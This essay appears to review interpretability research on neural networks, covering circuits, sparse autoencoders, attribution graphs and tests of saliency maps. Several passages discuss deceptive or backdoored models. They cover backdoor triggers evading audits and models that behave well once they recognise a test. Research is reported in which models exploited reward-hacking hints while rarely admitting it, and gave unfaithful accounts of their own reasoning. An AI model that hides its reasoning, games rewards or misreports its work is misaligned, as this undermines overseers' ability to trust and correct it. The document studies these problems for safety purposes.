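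Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to judge explanations of a network as scientists judge claims about nature, by testing predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. A user's satisfaction with an explanation does not test it in this way.

The team applied its strictest test to curve detectors, a family of units that each respond to curves at a particular angle. In the weights between an earlier, cruder curve detector and a later one, the positive values form a curve. The later unit's activation rises when the earlier one detects pieces of curve at a similar angle along the later unit's own curve, and falls when it detects curves at the opposite angle. The researchers then set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, using only their understanding of it, and the result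 closely imitated the original. In the interview, Olah said that they could splice such a replacement into the network.

This is very good evidence that they understood what the circuit mainly does. But they found many smaller weights whose role they did not know, and their tests could not rule out that some rare input also activates the units. This gap is minor in a study of vision but serious in an audit, because a backdoor's trigger is a rare input.

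The method also found features that nobody had thought to look for. Some units respond when one side of their area of the image has fine detail and the other side does not, which often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. Network dissection would probably have missed these units, since it can only use concepts on its list.

The work was slow and relied on inspecting units and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect the method to scale. Olah said in 2021 that the largest circuit the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

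### Features that share units

Besides size, another obstacle was that some units have several meanings. Olah and colleagues called these units polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* had already reported one that responds to both cats and cars. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

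Olah and colleagues found a possible reason for these units in the car circuit. The network had a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next it spread the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. In this invented example, two units hold three features. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair of numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

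| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Dog reading | Car reading | Lamp reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are correct when only one of the three things is present but too weak when a dog and a car appear together, so the arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together. But a researcher who examined only the first unit would find that all three things affect it, and would not find a dog detector.

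Superposition was much worse in language models. Amodei, Olah and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and in 2021 they began to study transformers there. They soon found some readable mechanisms, such as the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. If "Captain Ahab" has already appeared in a text and the model reads "Captain" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Captain" and makes the word that followed it, "Ahab", more likely. But most single units responded to unrelated words and ideas. Olah said in the talk that the approach's value for safety would "rise or fall" on solving superposition, because until then a model could contain features that nobody had found.

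### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tackled superposition with the sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activations into many features, few of them active at once. Let x be the list of activations in one layer. The autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each of its features, then tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

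Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, eᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the activations, and cᵢ and b are adjustable numbers. There are usually many more features than units. Training adjusts everything except x to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

with each direction kept at length 1. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily.

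In the example above, the dog picture produces the activations (1, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild them exactly with 1 unit of the dog direction. It could also use 2 units of dog, 1 of car and 1 of lamp, because the car and lamp directions together cancel one unit of dog. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first. The autoencoder finds directions that rebuild the activations with a small total strength, without being given labels such as "dog" or "car". A person or another AI model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

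The features found in a network can be quite abstract. Amodei's examples include hesitation, whether literal or figurative, and genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Researchers can also test a feature by strengthening it. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This confirms that the feature affects the output, but not that its label covers everything it responds to.

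Barez and colleagues list several weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, including features that never become active, duplicate features, and features that change when training is repeated from a different random start. The last is a problem for the view that features are the network's own fundamental units, since two runs on the same network should then find the same ones. Sparse autoencoders also never reconstruct the activations exactly, so a list of features will omit any dangerous behaviour that depends on the missing part.

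### Attribution graphs

A list of features is like a list of a program's variables, and researchers still have to find out how the features affect one another. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that draws this as an attribution graph for a single prompt. It works roughly as follows:

1. Train readable replacements for parts of the model. Each is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict what a part of the model will output from what goes in.
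2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's.
3. For each pair of features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight joining it to the later one. The result is the strength of the arrow between them.
4. Remove the features and arrows that have little effect on the answer, and group similar features.
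5. Change some of the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The graph leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A model that had memorised the answer would also output "Austin", so the answer alone does not show whether the model worked out the state first. A researcher can test the graph by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model. If the graph is right, the answer should become "Sacramento". Other graphs indicated that a model plans rhymes ahead when writing poetry and uses some of the same features in different languages.

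This brings researchers closer to the step-by-step account Olah wanted, but with some compromises. The arrows show how the replacement computes the answer, and the replacement only approximates the original network. Goh had said in 2019 that the team did not want approximations. The correction in step 2 makes the totals match, but the method does not explain what the correction contains. Transformers also have attention steps, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. The method takes as given which words each step copied from and does not explain why.

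A graph also covers only one prompt. It might expose the assistant that behaves well because it has recognised a test, since the recognition happens during the test. But if a backdoor's trigger is missing from the prompt, the features that respond to it would be inactive, so the graph would not expose the backdoor. Researchers could in principle find out about bicycles from the car unit's weights without a picture of one, but to find out something similar from a graph, they would already need a suitable prompt.

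Amodei wrote that people had found only a few circuits by hand and that a model probably contains millions. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But some researchers, including Neel Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, have since settled for a less complete understanding.

### Why researchers turned to reverse engineering

Later accounts often present reverse engineering as a reaction to the failures of attribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, describes it as developing from the serious limitations of saliency maps, LIME and SHAP. Olah's recollections partly support this. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) quotes posts from 2024 in which Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google who had been put off by saliency maps and said that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah coined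 the term "mechanistic interpretability" so that people like this would see that circuits were different and give them a second look. By then, randomization tests had added to the doubts about saliency maps.

Olah's account is good evidence about the name, but he gave it several years later, and the documents from the time have a different emphasis. Hubinger's post contrasts Olah's approach with work that approximates what a network does in particular cases. *Zoom In* contrasts it with attempts to find a simple explanation of a whole network. Neither presents saliency maps as the main reason for studying circuits.

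Continuity seems to me a better explanation of where the method came from.

The same people had made the feature visualizations, which gave them a picture for each unit and so made it possible to read the weights. Olah pointed out in the interview that researchers had often looked at the weights in a network's first layer, where the inputs are just colours, but almost never at those in later layers, because they did not know what the inputs there represented. According to *Zoom In*, Olah began reading the weights in 2018, the year *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised its own doubts about attribution.

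The threat of deceptive AI better explains who took up the method than how it began. *Zoom In* argues for the method by comparing circuits to cells under a microscope, and Olah wrote in 2019 that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". But explanations for users could not solve the problem of deceptive AI, so safety researchers turned to a method that might let them examine the network directly. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders made it central to the company, and Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on it in 2021. Concern about deception has continued to attract funding. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

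Saphra and Wiegreffe add a social explanation. Language researchers had been studying the insides of their models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. When Olah's group moved from images to language in 2021, it attracted newcomers from outside this field, many of whom feared that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at private workshops. Many established researchers did not know this community existed, and some who came across its work complained that it was reinventing their methods. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same friction and reports the newcomers' reply that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight.

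This history explains why reverse engineering came to look like a new field even where it used old methods. Barez and colleagues point to researchers who, in the 1990s, extracted the internal workings of small networks as finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to rules. Amodei acknowledges such earlier efforts but says Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything a network does.

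According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people were using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways by 2024: for research that identifies the causal steps inside a network, for any study of a network's insides, for the work of the mechanistic interpretability community, and for interpretability research in general. Olah had coined the term to mark a contrast with saliency maps, but it no longer did so because the community had taken up gradient-based attribution again.

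## Whether the explanations reflect what the model computes

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a neural network to compare a proposed one with, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They change something that ought to matter, such as the network's weights, the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest or the state of a game, and check whether the explanation and the behaviour change together. Attribution methods have been tested this way the most, and several popular ones did badly.

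### Replacing the trained weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector involves no neural network, so its output cannot explain one. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird" wherever the outline came from, so looking at a saliency map is a poor way to judge whether it reflects what the model computes.

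In their main test, they computed a trained network's map for a photograph, replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this layer by layer towards the input until they had replaced all the learned weights. A map that depends on what the network learned should change along the way. They ran the test on Inception v3, a Google image classifier, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

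| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change |
| Guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM | No change |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the plus and minus signs were scrambled |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | Looked similar, but the plus and minus signs were scrambled |

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. The guided backpropagation map for a zero still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation stays the same afterwards, it did not depend on the relationship between the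 scan and the diagnosis.

Integrated gradients gives this result because, with a black baseline, it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's own value. A bird in a photograph is still visible after the pixels are multiplied by random numbers. The signs of the products come from the network, however, and when Adebayo and colleagues took them into account, the correlation between the pixel rankings before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. An analyst who looked only at the shape could mistake the map of a network trained on nonsense for a legitimate map.

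They offer a partial explanation for guided backpropagation, based on a network with a single convolutional layer. Where the image is uniform, neighbouring units are all on or all off. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and this change shows up in the map even if the weights are random. So the fine detail that made these pictures attractive, such as the stripes on the tiger cat, may come mostly from the photograph.

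### How the randomization test can mislead

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had biased the test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image. An untrained network still passes on much of its input, so its map may highlight the digit, as the correct map for a trained network would. If the two maps agree, the saliency method may not be at fault.

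They designed tasks for which the correct map is known and should differ from an untrained network's. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Five kinds of object, including espresso, determined the label, and five others, including baboons, were irrelevant. After training, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted only the espresso, while their maps for a random network highlighted both halves. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and guided backpropagation's maps again differed clearly from those for a random network.

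Both results can be right. The map that guided backpropagation produces depends on the network when the network has learned to ignore part of the picture. But for an ordinary photograph of a single object, the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything, and most people who used the method used it on such photographs.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) worried about researchers using the randomization test to rank methods. Its results disagreed with those of another test, in which they blurred the patches that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but worse on the randomization test.

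One reason is that noise scores extremely well. Maps score well on the test when they change, and two maps of pure noise are uncorrelated. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues proved that the expected value of a standard measure of image similarity is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated.

A faithful map should also stay partly the same when some of a network's weights are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, whatever the weights in the layers above. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would therefore have misrepresented the network.

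They concluded that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right to me, though it does not fully resolve the concern about guided backpropagation, whose maps in the 2018 experiments stayed the same even after every layer was randomized. Researchers still read too much into a pass, since random noise would pass too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

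### Removing pixels and training again

If a map correctly identifies the pixels a network relies on, then removing those pixels should hurt. The difficulty, as Sundararajan and colleagues had warned, is that the network may fail simply because the damaged photographs are unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by training a new network on the damaged pictures. Their procedure, called remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

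1. Train a network and compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 90 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. The lower it is, the better the map was at finding informative pixels.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under the worst possible ranking, which removed the 12 useless features first, so that ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the useful features began to be removed.

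The main experiment used three large collections of photographs and 18 variants of the attribution methods, with five training runs for each setting. As controls, Hooker and colleagues removed pixels at random and removed those picked by an edge filter. These are the results for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 90 percent of the pixels gone:

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
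|---|---|
| None removed | 76.7% |
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

The three basic methods were generally worse than random selection at identifying pixels whose removal would reduce accuracy. There were a few exceptions when little was removed. For example, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random selection on ImageNet when 10 percent of the pixels were removed. Retraining made a very large difference. Without it, the original network's accuracy was 0.5 percent after 90 percent of the pixels were removed at random.

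VarGrad adds noise to the picture 15 times, computes a map for each noisy copy and scores each pixel by how much its value varies across the maps. A similar method, which squares the maps before averaging them, did about as well. Averaging the maps without squaring them, a popular way to make them look cleaner, did not beat removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the two successful methods worked, but noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

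A poor score does not prove that a map is unfaithful. Suppose a network recognises boats by the water around them and its map correctly highlights the water. If researchers remove the water and train a new network, it can learn to recognise hulls instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is a different model and that pictures contain a lot of duplicate information, but argued that a large fall in accuracy is still good evidence that a map is faithful.

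Later work weakened that argument too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, since removing exactly the pixels that show a bird leaves a hole shaped like a bird. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on small photographs with other methods. Removing up to 70 percent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP did not lower accuracy, while Grad-CAM did well. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage. When they smoothed their own method's maps, its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

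Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, explain why this is a problem. Blurring a finished map uses nothing except the map, so it cannot add information about the network. In symbols,

I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the map, k is the blurring, X is the picture, Z stands for the network and the attribution method, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another once the picture is known. Yet when they blurred maps from several methods on three sets of pictures, the benchmark score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. A later version of the benchmark, meant to remove some of its biases, favoured blurring in 78 of 81.

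They also compared two ways of removing pixels that don't depend on any network. On photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left 71 percent accuracy after retraining, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left 28 percent. Scattered holes are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than one large hole, so the benchmark favours maps made of large blobs. This may explain some of VarGrad's success, since it removed whole objects, but Song and colleagues' results do not show how much.

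### Changing the game

People who study game-playing agents usually want to know more than which pixels mattered, so they look at a saliency map and conclude that the agent is aiming, or avoiding an enemy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Atrey, Clary and Jensen, examined 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 were backed by any further experiment. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

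Most saliency methods alter pixels in ways that could never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues instead used versions of Breakout and Amidar that let an experimenter move any object or change the score. They trained their own agents and tested three claims.

In Breakout, the claim that the agent learns to aim at a tunnel through the bricks rested on the tunnel being bright on the map. If the claim is right, a tunnel somewhere else should be bright too. Shifting the bricks sideways made the tunnel less prominent on the left and more prominent on the right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the map was not evidence of a general skill of aiming at tunnels. Greydanus and colleagues had seen a similar bright spot in their Breakout agent. Their agent was a different network, so this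 result does not refute their reading, but it shows that the bright spot is not enough to support it.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map often highlighted the score display as brightly as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score to decide where to go next. To test this, researchers froze the display, made it count down from 3,000, reset it every few steps or filled it with random numbers. Each change altered the agent's rewards, often because the agent died early, so the display did affect its play. But the display's brightness on the map hardly changed, and it was only weakly related to how much the rewards had changed. The map therefore correctly marked the score as important but did not help explain how the agent used it.

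The last claim was that enemies light up as they come close, which would suggest that the agent watches for them. The team had formed this impression themselves from viewing the maps. Over 1,000 frames, they found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance and its brightness, so the maps did not show the pattern that people thought they saw. Moving the enemies nearer or further away also made almost no difference to their brightness.

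Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by experiment. This is good advice but much easier to follow in a simulated game than with a car on a road, where experimenters cannot reposition pedestrians to test how the car responds.

### What Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit that applies even if a program computes the attribution scores perfectly. They considered questions about what a model would do if one input changed a little, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

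A model with one input already shows the problem. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, so the score of a single input is the whole difference between the model's output and its output for the baseline. Here are three invented models of a loan decision, with a baseline income of 0 and an applicant whose income is 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score for income |
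|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Rises, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises, then falls | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Income gets a score of 1 in all three models, but a slightly higher income would help the applicant under one, make no difference under another and hurt the applicant under the third. The score correctly describes how the applicant compares with the baseline, but not the effect of a slightly higher income, which is what the applicant asked about.

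The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It needs three assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means here that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the range that the question is about. A black image or an average over the training data nearly always does.
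- The model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, including ones made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of ordinary size can represent these.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model has a certain property, such as rising with income. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting the property in a model that has it, and specificity the chance of correctly ruling it out in a model that does not, each measured on the least favourable model. Then

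specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than a coin flip. The proof generalises the table to any behaviour near the applicant and any score. Some model behaves that way and receives that score, because its output elsewhere can be adjusted to produce the score.

People draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. But an input can also score near zero if it raises the output in some places and lowers it in others.

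The theorem concerns the worst case, and real training may never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on images, where the inputs were single pixels.

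The theorem does leave some things possible. All these methods are reliable if the model is known to be a weighted sum. The gradient correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes, since that is what it measures. And someone who wants to know what a model does with a higher income can run it with a higher income. If the output can't change too abruptly, n random trials detect sensitivity to one input with probability

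1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is the range of the input and L is the steepest possible slope. For a 1 percent change in output, a 5 percent range and a slope of at most 1, five trials are enough for 92 percent. For ten inputs that may matter only in combination, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach works only for narrow questions that somebody has thought to ask.

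### What feature visualization can guarantee

A generated image is supposed to show what a unit responds to in ordinary pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes generated images and ordinary pictures in the same way. They used GoogLeNet, the classifier that Olah's team had studied, and chose its output units because each has a known target, such as "cat". If an image generated for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

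The similarity was scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of the network, generated images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no more similar to those for the generated cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

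Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs in texture from a photograph. But the difference persisted into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. The test covers only the output units of one network, so it does not show that pictures of units in the middle layers are equally unrepresentative.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a perfect visualization would let someone predict a unit's activation for a new picture. The person would have the images that activate the unit most and least, and both activations. Suppose three units have an activation of 0 for a blank image and 1 for a perfect cat. The first unit's activation rises in proportion to how catlike the picture is, the second's jumps to nearly 1 at the first sign of fur, and the third's stays near 0 until the cat is almost perfect. Their visualizations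 are identical, but their activations for a blurry cat are quite different, so the visualizations are not enough to predict them.

They proved that this problem is general. For neural networks, the two extreme images do not guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations. Nor do the images guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation will be nearer the highest or the lowest. Knowing that the unit's response only rises with each input does not help. Of the kinds of function they considered, only the simplest, such as a straight line with a single input, allow exact prediction.

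This result concerns guarantees, and images can be informative without one. Olah's team never relied on images alone, and Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using images to explore, then confirming any finding by other means. They add that a regulator who did not train the network should not rely on its visualizations, because whoever controls a network can make them misleading.

### Narrations and stated reasoning

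The randomization test also works as a thought experiment for explanations in words, even where nobody has run it. If a CoBot's decision-making component were replaced with a different one that made the same moves, its narration would not change, so the narration reflects the route or the log but not the planner's reasons. The answers from Hayes and Shah's system would not change either if the two controllers left the same log, and the Frogger commentary would be the same for a skilled player and a random one that both hopped left. The WHY program would do better, since different scores would usually produce different sentences. A short rule list passes trivially because the explanation is the model itself.

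Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question in a new form. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had clearly influenced the choice, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. The team also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

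An attribution graph that Anthropic published in the same year showed a similar mismatch. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining two paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it gave an explanation that a person would give, as in the Frogger commentary. It described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

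In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR replied to the work on hints. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may not mention the hint. METR used hints too complicated to follow without written reasoning, and that reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used them. This makes stated reasoning much more useful for catching long and difficult schemes than the 25 percent figure suggests. It is still weak evidence about influences that need no working out, such as a preference for pleasing the user, and models may be able to do more without writing it down as they improve.

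### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Reverse engineering should be subject to the same tests as saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. They scored the features with the usual automated method, in which a language model describes what activates a feature and the score depends on how well that description predicts where else the feature is active. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as those of trained models.

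A random model has learned nothing, so its features cannot be parts of a learned computation. A high score therefore cannot show that a sparse autoencoder has found such parts. As with the saliency maps, people had been judging the output partly by whether it made sense to them.

Yona and Greenfeld's objection also applies here. A transformer with random weights still passes on the words it reads, much as a random vision network passes on the strokes of a digit. Its activations may therefore contain a real, easily described feature that is active whenever the text contains "river". An untrained model should lack abstract features, such as the one for hesitation in Amodei's example. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely comparing them with those of random models.

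Researchers can strengthen a feature and see the output change, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is another defence of the explanations, but a successful edit does not show that the network uses that feature as a unit of its own computation, because many other directions also affect the output. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports experiments that left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on standard tests, including one of editing the model's behaviour through its features.

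The curve circuit that Olah's team rebuilt by hand is stronger evidence. It does not depend on whether a feature is easy to describe, and if the team had misunderstood the circuit, the rebuilt version would probably not have worked. Nobody has yet rebuilt more than a small part of a large language model this way.

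## Whether explanations help people judge a system

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it, so researchers have to test whether it helps by trying it on people. DARPA's teams did this with about 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them under supervision. Turek, the programme's second manager, listed the main lessons in a 2021 talk. People prefer a system that gives explanations to one that gives only decisions. Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need the help. They are more helpful when the system is wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. But interpreting them takes effort, which can make people perform worse.

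The preference for explanations is weak evidence that they help, because a person can like an explanation and trust the system more because of it without judging the system any better. DARPA called judging a system well appropriate trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and warns that the rate at which people agree with a system does not show how well they judge it. Suppose a program answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two users each accept 80 of its answers. The first user rejects exactly the 20 wrong answers and makes 100 correct decisions. The second accepts all the wrong answers, rejects 20 correct ones and makes only 60 correct decisions. An experimenter who measured only agreement would conclude that they relied on the program equally well.

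### Predicting what a system will do

DARPA treated the ability to predict a system as a sign of a good mental model. At Oregon State University, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested which explanations give people that ability. Their agent played a simple war game in which it had to attack something in one of four quadrants at each turn. It had learned a separate estimate for each of six types of reward, and chose the attack with the highest total:

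Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is a possible attack, and each term is the future reward of one type, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. The team drew each term as a bar. If attacking a large fort is expected to earn 120 points and lose 30 for harming allies, while attacking a small fort is expected to earn 60 and lose 5, the bars show why the agent prefers the large one, by 90 to 55. These explanations are faithful, since the agent chooses by adding up the same numbers. The team also made saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, for instance turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how each bar changed.

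The 124 participants had never studied AI. Some saw the bars, some the maps, some both and some neither. At each of 14 decisions they predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation they were given. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. People also learned different things from the bars and the maps. Eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates, which included penalties for attacking its friends even where it was not going to attack them. All eight had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps.

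Explanations helped much less with prediction. No type of explanation gave an advantage throughout, and no group improved with practice. In three of the decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. In one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which people without explanations could guess, while some of those with both tried to take everything they had seen into account. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than random guessing. A person can therefore give a better account of how an agent works without being able to predict its next action.

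A study at Rutgers University seems to show better predictions, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, explained a neural network that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in X-rays. For each X-ray, their program chose four examples from the training data: one pneumothorax that the network had found, one healthy lung that it had cleared, one false alarm and one miss. It preferred sets of examples that would teach a learner what the network would decide:

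P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

D is a set of four examples and Θ is the network's diagnosis. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a stand-in learner trained only on those examples would reach the same diagnosis. P(D) is the same for every permitted set.

Seven radiology residents and one medical student studied examples with saliency maps, then predicted a neural network's diagnosis of a new X-ray. They predicted correctly in 6 of 8 cases on average, compared with 4 expected from guessing. When asked whether they would certify the network for similar images, they said yes in 46 of the 64 cases where its diagnosis was right (72 percent) and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39 percent).

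The study had only eight participants, and none of them made predictions without an explanation, so it can't show how much the examples contributed. The saliency map is a bigger problem because it showed the probability of pneumothorax that the network had assigned to each pixel, and the network's diagnosis comes from those same probabilities. Participants saw the map for the new X-ray before they predicted the diagnosis, so it may have nearly given away the answer. In the certification task, adding the examples to the map made no reliable difference. Participants mostly certified the network when they agreed with it, which a doctor can do without an explanation.

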